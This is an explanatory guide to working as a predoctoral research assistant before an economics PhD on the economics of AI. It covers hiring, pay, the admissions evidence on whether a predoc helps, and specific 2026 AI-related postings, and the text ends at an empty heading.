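# Working as a predoctoral research assistant before a PhD in the economics of AI

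## Predoctoral research jobs and how economics PhD programmes choose students

A predoctoral research assistant, or predoc, is paid to work full time on other people's economic research for one to two years (sometimes three), after a first or master's degree and before a PhD. The job is also called a predoc. Most of these jobs are in the United States, at universities, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and research institutes. One or more economists supervise the predoc, set the tasks and usually write a recommendation letter for the predoc's PhD applications.

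People who want to study the economics of AI, meaning how AI affects growth, work, firms, markets and policy, consider predoctoral jobs because many of the research posts they hope for require a doctorate. For example, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Full-Time Postdoctoral Fellow* advertised a two-year post on transformative AI, starting in fall 2026. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The lab offered $85,000 to $90,000 and listed questions such as whether transformative AI would set off explosive growth and what it would do to wages. Applicants needed a PhD in economics, computer science or a related field by the start date, and the lab also wanted to see papers.

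A US economics PhD usually takes five to seven years, according to *Economics PhDs*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group in effective altruism (a movement to find and act on the most effective ways to do good). Students take classes for the first two years and then write a dissertation, usually teaching along the way. Pay is low, and 80,000 Hours repeats the common advice that only people willing to study 50 to 80 hours a week should start. It also warns of long stretches with little feedback. In return, students get a lot of freedom to choose their topics, which is why the group recommends the degree to people interested in AI policy or in global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good with limited resources. The review's job-market figures are old (the 0.8% unemployment rate for economics PhDs is from 2013), and the group calls the review a shallow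 investigation.

Rebecca Toseland, who directs Yale's predoc programme, said that a PhD takes about six years. Her estimate comes from *PRE Workshop 2026 Recordings* (2026), which covers two panels held for applicants by PREDOC, a consortium of universities and research institutions. A two-year predoc beforehand makes it about eight years between the first degree and the first job that requires a doctorate.

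### Getting hired

Employers advertise on the consortium's site, predoc.org, on the job pages of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, a network of US economists), on EconJobMarket and on department websites. An applicant from the 2024–25 season reports in *Applying for Predoctoral Positions in Social Sciences and Business* that these listings can carry more than 150 posts between July and the following August. Economics departments mostly post before the new year and business schools after it. Opportunity Insights, a Harvard institute that studies economic mobility, set a deadline of 1 October 2026 in its advertisement *Predoctoral Fellow* for jobs that start in July 2027, so a student who wants a job with such an early deadline has to apply in the first weeks of the final year.

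Applicants first submit a CV, a cover letter and transcripts, sometimes with a sample of code or writing. At most universities, each professor chooses from the pool of applicants rather than leaving the choice to a central committee. Jonathan Dingel, who hires predocs at Columbia and directs its PhD admissions, told the PREDOC audience to imagine a busy person scanning a spreadsheet of about 200 names.

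Applicants who pass that stage usually get a data task. They receive a dataset and some questions, and return a short report and their code. A typical task is to clean the data and run a regression, the standard method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. The supervising economists check whether the answer is right and whether a colleague could read the code. Until recently, Dingel's task ended with a regression that AI tools got wrong. Dingel now doubts they would still get it wrong, and asks applicants to describe how they used AI and where they had to correct it. Other professors may forbid AI use.

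The next step is an interview, which often lasts about 20 minutes. Dingel likes to ask applicants about the hardest technical problem they have solved, and finds that many describe whatever took the most labour, when a clever shortcut would have been more impressive. Professors tend to check references last. Offers can have short deadlines. Anna Volpp, a predoc at the University of Chicago's business school, had to either accept an early offer or risk waiting for a later one. Volpp had applied for about five posts, while others apply for more than 20.

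### The work, the pay and the courses

Most of the job is data work. Predocs find datasets, clean them, merge them, run regressions and turn the results into tables and figures. They also read the earlier literature, check drafts and prepare slides. Some employers supervise them more closely than others. Pascal Noel, a finance professor at Chicago, meets the whole team for 20 minutes every day and holds an hour-long meeting on each active project about once a week. Vaishali Garga, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, says assistants there split their time between academic papers that take two or three years and briefings, about every six weeks, for the committee that sets US interest rates.

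A 2026 advertisement on Columbia University's *Pre-Doctoral Fellowship* page offered $68,000 a year plus benefits for a post with the behavioural economists David Laibson, James Choi and John Beshears. The post runs from mid-June 2026 to mid-July 2027, with a possible second year. The salary is well above what a PhD student lives on, but a graduate with the same coding skills could hope to earn much more in finance or technology.

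Many predocs take a course or two while working, most often real analysis, the proof-based theory behind calculus. Toseland described a typical Yale predoc as arriving with mathematics up to linear algebra and still needing real analysis. Employers often pay some or all of the tuition. Predocs study in the evenings, or during working hours if the supervising economist agrees, so it is worth settling the arrangement before accepting an offer.

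Predocs usually apply to PhD programmes in the autumn of their second year, so someone who starts in July 2027 would apply in autumn 2028. The supervising economist therefore writes the recommendation letter after about fifteen months of work, and courses from the final spring come too late to count. A few predocs apply in their first autumn, after only a few months in the job.

### How the job spread

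Toseland recalls that predocs did not exist almost 20 years ago, when Toseland went straight from college to graduate school. The best-known evidence of the change comes from Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, who studied which new PhDs rise to the top of the academic job market. Bryan defined these "stars" by their flyouts, the campus visits where departments invite their favourite candidates to present their work, according to Sablik (2019) in the Richmond Fed's magazine. Invitations from more prestigious departments counted for more. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) reports that the sample had 226 people, whose histories Bryan took from CVs, job market papers and LinkedIn.

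*Survey of Pre-Doctoral Research Experiences in Economics*, by Huang, Liang and Russel, reports Bryan's finding that none of the stars of 2013–14 had worked as a research assistant at a university before the PhD, while one fifth of the 2017–18 stars had. That fifth is only about nine people if the 226 stars are spread evenly over the five seasons. Bryan's figures also cover only the beginning of the boom, since a star of 2018 would have been a predoc around 2011 or 2012. Because Bryan looked only at people who had succeeded, the study shows that the path became more common among them but not whether it helped.

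By 2020 the practice had its own organisation, PREDOC, whose flyer listed 19 members, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford and the Federal Reserve System (PREDOC, 2020). The flyer estimated that several hundred full-time assistants were hired each year and described this as a new trend. Roberto Gonzalez, a predoc at Stanford, estimates that the university alone now has around 90 predocs across its business school, economics department and other schools. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington has about 150 research assistants, of whom perhaps 40% to 50% go on to a PhD.

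The most detailed account of the job is also from 2020. In June and July of that year, Huang, Liang and Russel (2020) surveyed current and recent predocs, whom they contacted through Twitter and at universities, Federal Reserve offices and think tanks (*Data Appendix for "Survey of Pre-Doctoral Research Experiences in Economics"*). Of the 258 people who finished the questionnaire, they kept 203, all in recent full-time jobs at US institutions.

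| Huang and colleagues, 2020 | University posts (138 people) | Other posts (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Took a coding test to get the job | 75% | 15% |
| Median share of work time spent cleaning data | 40% | 30% |
| Median share spent analysing data | 35% | 30% |
| Median salary band | $50,000–55,000 | $55,000–60,000 |
| Employer supports visas | 74% | 25% |
| Has or expects a joint paper with the supervising economist | 29% | 65% |
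| Does not plan to apply for a PhD | 5% | 22% |

The median predoc in both groups reported a 40-hour week. Coding tests at universities most often lasted five to nine hours, and 85% of those who took one used Stata, a statistics package. Just over half of all respondents said the job had made them keener to do a PhD. Respondents were also a privileged group, and 63% of those at universities had a parent with at least a master's degree.

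These numbers are dated, because Huang and colleagues collected them before AI tools could write usable code and asked people to describe their work as it had been before the pandemic. The salary bands look low next to $68,000, though inflation accounts for much of the gap. The sample was not random either, since people who liked the job or badly wanted to complain about it may have been more likely to answer. In the open comments, one respondent wrote, "You are trading pay for recommendations", and others praised the chance to try out research before committing to it. The most common advice on choosing a post was to talk to people who had worked for the hiring economist before.

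### What admissions committees look for

In *Ph.D. Admissions Advice*, Guren (2024), an economist at Boston University, explains that PhD programmes exist to train researchers, so admissions committees try to guess who will do good research. Nearly everything in an application is indirect evidence of whether the applicant will.

Mathematics is the sign that applicants can most easily plan for. Harvard's graduate school, GSAS, does not require real analysis for the economics PhD but notes that most successful applicants now take it. The course mostly serves to show ability; Garga told the workshop audience that she does not use real analysis in her daily work and that it is just something a PhD application needs these days. Committees also look at test scores, especially on the quantitative part of the GRE, a standardised exam for graduate school, where the top mark is 170. 80,000 Hours advises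 a score of at least 165 and a grade average of 3.5 out of 4. The GRE threshold may be out of date. Iowa State University's *Class profile* (2025) shows an average of 167 among the 11 students who entered its economics PhD in fall 2025, and Iowa State is not among the departments that most predocs have in mind.

*So you want to go to graduate school?* (Jones, Schuhmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of admissions coordinators at economics PhD programmes. The coordinators said that grades in mathematics and economics, recommendation letters and the quantitative GRE score mattered most. They cared more about the strength of a letter than the prominence of its writer. Coordinators who placed their programmes in the top 25 gave extra weight to strong letters and the rank of the applicant's undergraduate college. They were also less likely than others to dismiss the letter writer's prominence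 or the applicant's programming skills as unimportant. What coordinators say matters can differ from what sways a committee with hundreds of files to read.

One predoc who answered the survey by Huang and colleagues advised that a letter from a "top" or at least tenured professor counts for much more in admissions. Part of the reason may be that committees find a familiar writer easier to interpret. If almost every letter is favourable, praise alone carries little information. A committee that has read ten letters by the same professor knows what that professor means by "among my best students", can rank this year's candidate against earlier ones, and may know how some of them fared. The professor also has a reason not to exaggerate, because they will want committees to believe next year's letters. A teacher who sends one student to graduate school every five years may write just as honestly,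 but the committee has nothing to compare the letter with.

This reasoning fits the coordinators' preference for strong letters over prominent writers, since someone who writes letters often need not be famous. It would also help explain the appeal of the predoc, because an economist who hires predocs every year has many such letters to write. Dingel, for example, has hired about two dozen in a decade. It is harder to tell whether working for such an economist improves the odds of admission.

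Publications matter less than many applicants fear. Noel thinks committees treat a predoc who co-authored a paper much like one who only worked on it, since they know most academic projects run longer than any one assistant's job. Peter Wilschke had no publications when he left the Federal Reserve Board after two years and started a PhD in health policy at Harvard.

### Fewer places

Several universities have cut PhD admissions since 2025. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which includes economics, cut them by roughly half across its divisions in fall 2025 as it tried to close a $365 million deficit. In May 2026 its dean announced a partial reversal for the next cycle, according to the Harvard Crimson report reposted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026). Brown reduced admissions to about 80% of its targets, according to its provost in The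 Brown Daily Herald's *Brown to reduce PhD admissions by 20% this application cycle* (2025). The New School for Social Research in New York paused its economics PhD for 2026–27. The Harvard and Brown figures cover many subjects, so the cuts in economics may have been larger or smaller than average.

Yale chose a slower method of reducing enrolment. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate School will limit enrollment* reports that each programme in the humanities and social sciences must cut its total enrolment by 13% by 2028. The cut has to come from new classes, so if a PhD takes six years and three entering classes bear the whole reduction, each must shrink by about a quarter. A predoc who starts in July 2027 would enter a PhD in 2029, after the tightest years, although the magazine expects the lower target to be permanent.

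## Does a predoc raise the chance of admission?

Predocs often think the job helps with admission. In 2022 Reinstein, an economist at the research group Rethink Priorities, posted advice about economics PhDs on the Effective Altruism Forum. A working predoc replied that the job was becoming a "soft requirement" for top programmes, meaning that it isn't formally required but few people get in without it. The predoc had looked at who got into the top five or so programmes that year and found that nearly all had either done a predoc or come from abroad with a master's degree. The few exceptions were mostly students from places like Harvard and MIT who wanted to do economic theory.

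Like Bryan's study of star graduates, the comment covers only people who succeeded. If 80% of admitted applicants have done a predoc, but so have 80% of rejected applicants, the job made no difference. PREDOC, the consortium that promotes these jobs, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a predoc "isn't a prerequisite" for a PhD, though it can make an application more competitive.

The commenter also recommended the job for reasons that have little to do with admission. Predocs have to pick up technical skills quickly, they see how current research gets done, and they find out whether they enjoy it. Some then decide against a PhD, which is much better to learn in a paid job than in the third year of a doctorate. Sablik reports that about 55% of research assistants at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond between 2010 and 2018 went on to PhD programmes and 31% went straight into other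 employment.

Broady (2026), in *Who's Earning Doctorates in Economics and What Factors Contribute to Success*, recommends research assistant jobs and predocs as stepping stones for students whose colleges rarely send anyone to a PhD, because these students may hear about doctoral study too late to prepare for it. Broady, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, draws partly on a 2024 roundtable of 25 people from colleges and employers. The paper's most striking numbers come from the American Economic Association's summer programme for undergraduates, whose participants were 26 percentage points more likely to complete a PhD. That programme offers a summer of graduate-level classes, so we may not learn much from it about the effect of two years of data work.

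### The view from an admissions office

Northwestern's admissions chairs disagree with the commenter. In *Do you need a predoc to apply?*, they tell applicants that a predoc is unnecessary and "need not improve your chances of being admitted". They read hundreds of recommendation letters a year, and infer from them that many if not most predocs do largely mechanical work, such as cleaning data and reviewing literature. PhD students learn those skills quickly anyway. The chairs care more about creativity, economic insight and communication, and they think this work gives predocs little chance to show those qualities.

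The chairs also discount the letters, because supervising economists rarely write weak ones for their predocs. They regard a good letter as part of a predoc's compensation. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested in Marginal Revolution's *Are pre-docs in economics a good idea?* (2020) that professors were receiving personal services in exchange for their letters.

The chairs know their own decisions best, so their view deserves serious weight from applicants to Northwestern. But they give no figures for how many of the people they admit have done a predoc. They admit about 11% of all applicants, and they would find it hard to know how a particular application would have looked without two years of research. Northwestern also has a strong group of theorists, and a department that does mostly empirical work might value the experience more. Dingel, who sees both predocs and PhD applicants at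 Columbia, told the PREDOC workshop that the qualities of a good predoc and a strong PhD applicant are "not perfectly correlated" but overlap reasonably well.

The argument about letters proves less than it seems to, because professors seldom write weak letters for undergraduates either, and committees can still compare a predoc with the same professor's earlier predocs.

### What CVs can and cannot show

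Other evidence, from the CVs of people finishing their PhDs, suggests that a predoc does help. *The path to an economics PhD* (Schlauch and Startz, 2018) studies graduates of the 50 highest-ranked US programmes. Among graduates of the top five who had an American first degree, nearly 60% had worked as research assistants between college and the PhD. A fuller 2017 draft covers 612 CVs from the 2016–17 job market, 280 from people with American first degrees. It compares people with similar college rankings, majors and honours, and finds that former research assistants had attended PhD programmes ranked more than five places higher. The difference was much larger for women than for men.

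Wei (2022), *Would Origin and Type of Undergraduate Universities Affect Ph.D. Ranking?*, an undergraduate thesis advised by Startz, repeated the exercise with 603 CVs from the 2021–22 job market. Former full-time research assistants had attended programmes ranked about 2.6 places higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 places higher to 0.1 lower (standard error 1.4), so the result is only suggestive.

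Both studies could have produced these results even if the job had no effect, because of what economists call selection. Suppose that 100 students apply for predocs, professors hire the 50 strongest, and all 100 later apply for PhDs. The 50 they hired will get into better programmes because they were stronger to begin with.

Dingel told a workshop audience that a professor hiring a predoc considers whether the candidate will make a strong PhD applicant two years later, and probably cares about the placement record of past predocs. Schlauch and Startz found that graduates of higher-ranked colleges were much more likely to have had a research job. Huang and colleagues found that university predocs had attended colleges ranked about as highly as those of recent job candidates from top PhD programmes. A CV may list honours, but it usually omits test scores and never contains the recommendation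 letters, so researchers can only partly correct for this selection when they compare applicants using CVs.

The CVs also come only from people who reached the end of a PhD. About 40% of students who start an economics PhD never finish, and Schlauch and Startz point out that research experience might help people complete a good programme rather than get into one. They warn against a causal reading but still think research experience is worthwhile for students at ranked American colleges.

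### Adding the list of applications

*Apply or Defer?* (Laux, 2024) uses data on where people applied, which the CV studies lacked. Laux collected 530 profiles from Urch.com, a forum where applicants anonymously post their profiles and results each year. The profiles cover 2007 to 2022, and 28% include a predoc. They list grades, test scores, courses, research experience, every programme the person applied to, and every programme that admitted them.

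Laux's first outcome is the median rank of the programmes that admitted someone. A person with offers from programmes ranked 12th, 20th and 35th gets a 20, and lower is better. In simplified form, the regression is:

median rank = *a* + *b* × predoc + profile + background + application set + error

The profile covers grades, scores, courses and other research experience. The background covers the year, the standing of the applicant's undergraduate university and whether the applicant sounded positive about the letters. The application set is the number of programmes the applicant applied to in each band of the rankings. The number *b* is the difference between predocs and other applicants who match them on everything else in the equation.

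Laux added these controls in stages. The 95% ranges below are each estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Outcome | Held fixed | Predocs compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank of offers | Profile | 5.6 places better | 2.4 to 8.9 better |
| Median rank of offers | Profile, background | 3.3 places better | 0.1 to 6.6 better |
| Median rank of offers | Profile, background, application set | 0.16 places worse | 2.3 better to 2.6 worse |
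| Best offer | Profile, background, application set | 0.03 places worse | 2.5 better to 2.5 worse |
| Chance of a top-10 offer | Profile, background, application set | 2.5 points lower | 10.7 lower to 5.7 higher |
| Chance of an offer from ranks 11–30 | Profile, background, application set | 2.1 points higher | 5.2 lower to 9.4 higher |

Predocs' advantage in median rank disappears when Laux compares people who applied to the same number of programmes in each band. Predocs apply to more top programmes, which gives them more chances of getting into one. The CV studies could not adjust for applications, which may explain why their results resemble Laux's earlier rows.

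These estimates are close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. About 34% of the sample had a top-10 offer, and the data are compatible with a predoc raising that chance by five percentage points or lowering it by ten. A gain of five places in the rank of the best offer, which is roughly what the 2017 draft would suggest, looks too large to fit the data.

With the same controls, Laux found that applicants who had taken real analysis had a best offer ranked 4.4 places higher, and that those who had taken a first PhD course in microeconomics were 11 percentage points more likely to get a top-10 offer. If a predoc made as much difference as the microeconomics course among applicants with otherwise similar files, Laux would probably have found it.

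### How far to trust the zero

About four fifths of the profiles date from 2007 to 2014, before the job became common. Only around 50 people posted between 2018 and 2022, and about 14 of them were predocs if the usual 28% share held. In Laux's year-by-year estimates, the difference in median rank was close to zero for those last five years, and the results for the best offer varied too much to be useful.

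The effect of a predoc on admission may have changed since then. If most rivals now have one, an applicant without one may be at a disadvantage, as the Forum commenter believes. Or the job may have become a weaker signal because so many people have done it. *Predocs*, an online guide by someone who won three such jobs at the London School of Economics, calls the job both a soft requirement and "a much-diluted signal of quality". Laux has too few recent cases to settle this.

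The sample also leaves out anyone rejected by every programme. Suppose a predoc helps a weak applicant, who would otherwise have had no offers, get one from a programme ranked 60th. The applicant benefits, but now enters the data with a median rank of 60 and makes predocs as a group look worse. People who post on such a forum are also unusual. Their median score on the quantitative GRE was 169 out of 170, and 77% had taken real analysis.

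Laux's final model holds fixed the set of programmes each person applied to, which is right if predocs would have applied to the same programmes anyway. But a supervising economist may tell a predoc that the top programmes are within reach, and the predoc may then apply to more of them and get into one. The model doesn't count that as an effect of the job. Applicants also choose their lists according to how strong they think they are. A student who applies to ten top programmes straight from college probably has some other strength that the forum data miss, so comparing that student with a predoc who has the same list may understate the job's benefit.

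Courses create a similar difficulty. When someone takes real analysis during a predoc and gets a better offer because of it, the regression attributes the gain to real analysis.

Laux also could not see applicants' recommendation letters, and argues that this omission should make the estimated effect of a predoc too high. Predocs tend to get good letters, and good letters help applicants get in, so the estimate must include some of the letters' effect.

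That reasoning works if the aim is to measure what a predoc adds apart from the letter. But most applicants want to know what happens if they take the job, and the letter is a large part of what they gain from it. A model that leaves letters out is better for them because its estimate includes the letter's benefit. Laux removes a little of that benefit by controlling for how applicants described their letters. This control probably has a limited effect, since the computer program counted a description as positive if it found any positive wording, and Laux calls the measure crude.

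The forum posts also omit some of applicants' strengths and weaknesses, which could bias the result in either direction. Professors may hire people who were already strong in ways the posts do not show, which would make the predoc look more useful than it is. But people may also take a predoc because their undergraduate letters were weak, which would have the opposite effect. We cannot tell from Laux's data which effect is larger.

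Laux's results therefore count most against the idea that two years as a predoc will by themselves improve the chances of an applicant who already has the right courses and would apply to the same programmes anyway. They are less relevant to someone who would use the job to change the rest of their application.

### A master's degree, or applying straight away

PREDOC describes a predoc and a master's degree as similar credentials for PhD applications, but predocs earn a salary while most master's students pay tuition. Harvard Business School, for example, advertises $70,500 plus benefits for a predoc starting in June 2027. Reinstein warns that many master's programmes exist mainly to make money, though some aimed at future researchers are better. For everyone except theorists, the Forum commenter would choose a predoc at a top institution over a master's at one, because predocs learn more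 relevant skills and spend more time with the professors who write their letters.

The data give Americans little reason to prefer the master's. Schlauch and Startz found no significant benefit from having one, and in Wei's sample people with an earlier graduate degree had attended programmes ranked about 2.3 places lower.

In the top-five programmes that Schlauch and Startz studied, 75% of international students had arrived with a graduate degree, although in many countries that is the normal route. Laux's estimates imply that for applicants from countries where English is not the first language, a master's was associated with a median offer about 3.7 places better, though the evidence for this is weak. The figure Laux reports is larger, at more than five places, because it measures the difference from Americans, for whom a master's was associated with offers 1.5 places worse.

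Northwestern's chairs recommend a third option, which is to apply for the PhD before looking for a predoc, or at the same time, and then decide. Dingel estimates that each PhD application costs about $100, so the 12 applications of Laux's median applicant would cost $1,200. That is a significant expense for a student, but a small one compared with spending two years on a predoc. The timing is awkward, because most PhD programmes make their first offers by early April, and a professor who wants an answer about a predoc in the autumn will not wait that long.

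Students can also get research experience before they graduate. In Laux's data, people who had written a senior thesis were 8 percentage points more likely to get an offer from a programme ranked 11 to 30. For those who had worked as part-time research assistants in college, the best offer came from a programme ranked 1.8 places higher on average, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

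### Who gains most

Theorists seem to gain least from a predoc, and the commenter and the Northwestern chairs more or less agree on this. Cleaning data does little to show that someone can build a model, and advanced coursework shows this more directly. The same probably applies to someone who wants to model how transformative AI would affect growth.

The two sides disagree most about empirical economists, such as people who want to measure how AI affects wages or firms. The commenter thinks a predoc teaches them the skills they will need as researchers. The chairs agree that the skills are useful but expect any PhD student to learn them quickly. Laux does not separate applicants by field, so empirical economists could benefit more than the average suggests.

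Applicants from little-known universities have the most room to improve. In the 2017 draft by Schlauch and Startz, Americans from unranked colleges ended up in PhD programmes ranked about 20 places lower than those of comparable people, and none was in a top-15 programme. A letter from an economist whom admissions committees know could help these applicants a great deal. *Deciding if a PhD is right for you*, by J-PAL, a network of researchers who study poverty, recommends a master's degree for much the same reason. But these applicants are also much less likely to get a research job in the first place, which limits the predoc's value as the stepping stone Broady describes. This hiring pattern gives some support to Cowen's worry that predocs would make economics more elite and more dependent on where people went to college.

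Applicants who haven't taken a course in real analysis have the clearest reason to do a predoc, and even the sceptics accept this reason. Laux suggests a predoc for applicants who still need the course or a better GRE score. The Northwestern chairs call the job a "paid gap year" in which to take such classes, but add that many of their own students take them in the first year of the PhD.

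## Which predoc to take: one on AI or one with a well-connected economist?

The predoc who replied to Reinstein on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a good reason for each choice. The predoc had "severely underestimated" how much it matters to care about the research. Predocs who don't care about it are less motivated and get less done, so they learn less and the job helps their applications less. Their recommendation letters are probably weaker too, since a supervising economist can only praise work they have done. This favours a job on AI for someone who cares most about AI.

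But the same commenter thought much of a predoc's value lies in a recommendation letter from a professor "tightly integrated into the network of top academic economists". This favours working for such a professor on almost any topic. The two pieces of advice conflict when the only offer on AI comes from someone admissions committees don't know.

Someone who cares about AI might also dislike a research job on it. A predoc who studies how companies use AI may spend months matching company names across two datasets. Someone who follows every new model might hate this but enjoy a project on pensions with a cleverer research design. The commenter's advice was about being interested in the kind of research, which includes the methods as well as the topic.

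### Letters from effective altruism organisations

Reinstein hoped that research assistant jobs at effective altruism organisations could become equivalent to predocs. The commenter doubted this would happen in the foreseeable future, because those organisations would first have to attract senior researchers with close ties to professors at top departments. Reinstein was "a bit hopeful", replying that a recommendation letter's credibility matters more than its writer's academic status. Reinstein and others at these organisations already had good connections, and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford was closely tied to academia.

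Reinstein's distinction fits the survey in which admissions coordinators cared more about the strength of a letter than the prominence of its writer. But a letter writer needs time to become credible. If committees trust professors partly because they can compare this year's letter with earlier ones, the first few predocs at an organisation that has never sent anyone to a PhD are at a disadvantage. The disadvantage would be smaller if the letter came from an economist who had moved there from a university and still knew people on the committees. Neither side of the exchange offered data on how applicants with such letters had fared.

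### The Oxford programme

The Global Priorities Institute set up its predoc programme because many young people with economics degrees wanted to do global priorities research, but few senior economists worked on it. In its announcement, for people finishing their degrees by spring 2019, the institute expected to take two fellows for one or two years each. They would assist both the institute's senior researchers and professors in Oxford's economics department, and would have desks in the department. With permission, they could take a course from the department's two-year master's degree. So a fellow could hope to work on an unusual subject and still leave with a recommendation letter from an Oxford economist.

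The institute required applicants to want an academic career in global priorities research, and discouraged those who planned to work on mainstream development economics or domestic policy. It tentatively considered theory more useful than data work at that stage. Researchers comparing policies by their very long-run effects have little directly relevant data and first need a framework for the comparison. The institute therefore pointed students towards fields such as microeconomic theory and the economics of catastrophic risk.

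A later advertisement, the Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-Doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, offered £29,614 to £35,326 a year for a job starting around September 2022. The fellow would also do some independent research and help plan the institute's work in economics. The institute said it would try to match the fellow with an Oxford professor who had related interests, or else with another economist affiliated with the institute. An applicant who wanted the job mainly for an Oxford professor's letter would have needed to ask which to expect.

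After closing, the Global Priorities Institute listed 14 placements of former predocs: two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics, and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT's Sloan business school, Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich. That looks excellent for such a small programme, but the institute did not say how many predocs it had hired. Two a year from 2019 to 2024 would make 12, so it probably hired more than two in some years. The list could include everyone, but if the institute hired 20, six people are missing, and they may have been rejected everywhere or may never have applied.

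Even a complete record of placements would not show whether the programme helped. Suppose it had 20 fellows, 14 of whom went on to these universities. The best comparison would be with the 20 applicants the institute came closest to hiring. If 14 of them also reached similar universities, the programme made no visible difference to placements, but if only seven did, it may have doubled a fellow's chances. The published list is compatible with both. The institute looked for people with strong mathematics and earlier research experience, many of whom would have done well anyway.

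The institute closed at the end of July 2025, but some older advice still recommends it. 80,000 Hours' *Research into global priorities* calls it the only major academic centre focused on this research and one of the top places to work. The page now has a notice that the review is out of date and that some of the organisations in it have closed. The notice directs readers to a newer review of macrostrategy, which covers big-picture questions about the future in light of transformative AI. The older review also argues that an economics PhD is useful training with better backup options than philosophy, and that argument doesn't depend on the institute. Reinstein's hopes for letters from effective altruism organisations depend on it more, since it was the only one Reinstein named as an example of strong academic ties.

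Some of the institute's work on AI continues elsewhere. Philip Trammell, an affiliate who wrote a paper with the economist Anton Korinek on economic growth under transformative AI, became a postdoc at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, according to Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell*.

### What GovAI offers

People interested in AI and economics also often consider the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has offices in London and Washington. As of late November 2026, GovAI listed no predocs or other jobs assisting an economist for a year or two, but it did have several openings for people who want to run their own projects.

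GovAI's *Research Scholar* describes the closest option, a one-year visiting post. Scholars choose their own projects, and the suggested areas include the economics of AI. They usually meet a supervisor every week or two. GovAI requires no particular degree, but the most promising candidates tend to have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience. Scholars in London typically earn £75,000 to £95,000, more than twice what the Oxford institute paid. Applications are currently closed.

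A supervisor could write a letter about a scholar's ideas and judgement, which Northwestern's admissions chairs say predocs get little chance to show. But the supervisor may not be an economist, and the scholar would probably get less practice with the methods of academic economics. Someone who already has a strong letter from an economics professor would lose less by taking this job than someone who still needs one.

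GovAI also runs three-month fellowships. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays £12,000 for independent research with a supervisor, from January to April. GovAI accepts about one applicant in 200 for its seasonal fellowships, according to its advertisement for a *Talent Program Manager*. A fellowship is too short to replace a predoc but could come before one. GovAI's *Research Fellow* posts are longer, but they are for people with substantial research experience.

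Korinek seems the most obvious person linked to GovAI for a future economist to work with. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has described Korinek as GovAI's lead on the economics of AI. Korinek is also a professor at the University of Virginia and directs its Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, according to the university's Darden School of Business. The initiative has advertised an administrative job, for a manager or associate director, but no predoc with Korinek appears among the autumn 2026 posts on PREDOC's job board. An applicant could still ask Korinek about one.

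### Predocs on AI in 2026

Economists at other institutions also hire predocs to work on AI. In late November 2026, the PREDOC job board, *Opportunities*, listed a position with Omeed Maghzian and Neil Thompson at MIT, studying how firms adopt AI. Four other advertisements from 2026 give more detail about the work and the terms.

| Supervising economists | Research | Length | Salary | Where earlier predocs went |
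|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghzian and Thompson, MIT | Firms' adoption of AI, using detailed data on individual firms | Not in the listing | Not in the listing | Not in the listing |
| Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, MIT | Inequality, technology and work | One year, renewable | $69,294 | PhDs, master's degrees and other careers; no universities named |
| Tania Babina, Maryland | Firms' investment in AI and its effects | One to two years | $50,000–55,000 | Harvard, Chicago, Wharton and NYU |
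| Elliott Ash, W. Bentley MacLeod and Suresh Naidu, at ETH Zurich, Yale and Columbia | Applied economics using text data and AI methods | One to three years | About $63,000 | Princeton, NYU and LSE, among others |
| Andrew J. Scott, Ellison Institute, Oxford | Effects of AI and robotics on growth, work and society | One year, renewable | Not in the advertisement | Not in the advertisement |

The job with Maghzian and Thompson shows why applicants should ask who will write the letter. Maghzian had recently finished a doctorate when the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy introduced its new postdocs in October 2025. Someone at that stage may be an excellent supervisor with plenty of time for a predoc, but has had few chances to write letters that committees can compare. Thompson leads one of the initiative's research groups, so a letter from Thompson, or from both, may be easier for a committee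 to interpret.

At the University of Maryland, Babina wanted a predoc to improve measures of how much individual firms invest in AI, find new ones, and help study how those investments affect firms and workers. In the advertisement, *Pre-Doctoral Researcher*, Babina promised close mentorship, feedback on research ideas and help with PhD applications. Funding was guaranteed for two years, which matters because most predocs apply for PhDs in their second autumn. The low salary is a drawback. Applications closed on 31 March 2026, so new applicants would have to wait for another opening.

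Yale, Columbia, and ETH Zurich's *Predoc in Economics and AI* is a job with Ash, MacLeod and Naidu, who use machine learning and language models to study economic and social questions, often from large collections of text. Despite the title, a predoc there might learn a lot about AI tools without studying what AI does to the economy. The job may still be good preparation, because predocs take part in every step of the research, from planning projects to writing papers. They can also spend time at all three universities. The team wants people who already know causal inference, the methods for separating an effect from a correlation, and who will fill any gaps in their skills before they start. Applications closed on 1 March 2026.

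A predoc at MIT's Stone Center might get both AI research and a well-known letter writer. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Autor is one of the best-known economists of technology and work. According to MIT Stone Center's *James M. and Cathleen D. Stone Center Predoctoral Researcher, Workforce* (2026), research may cover the effects of technological change on workers, the use of AI to extend their expertise, globalisation or the causes of inequality. The centre assigns people partly according to what its projects need, so applicants should find out which project they would join. The wider group that runs the programme has about three predocs for each faculty member, which suggests that predocs can get some attention from their letter writers. The priority deadline was in August, but the centre is still taking applications until it fills its places, for jobs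 starting by 15 July 2027. Applicants need the right to work in the US.

Other openings on the PREDOC board include one at Harvard Business School with Rembrand Koning on AI and entrepreneurship. Kawin Ethayarajh at Chicago's business school is hiring for work ranging from training AI models to the economics of AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies AI and productivity, is one of 14 economists in Stanford's joint predoc programme, whose main deadline was 8 October. Most of the 14 work on other subjects, so an applicant who cares mostly about AI would need to know how the programme matches predocs with economists.

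### Is the Ellison Institute still hiring?

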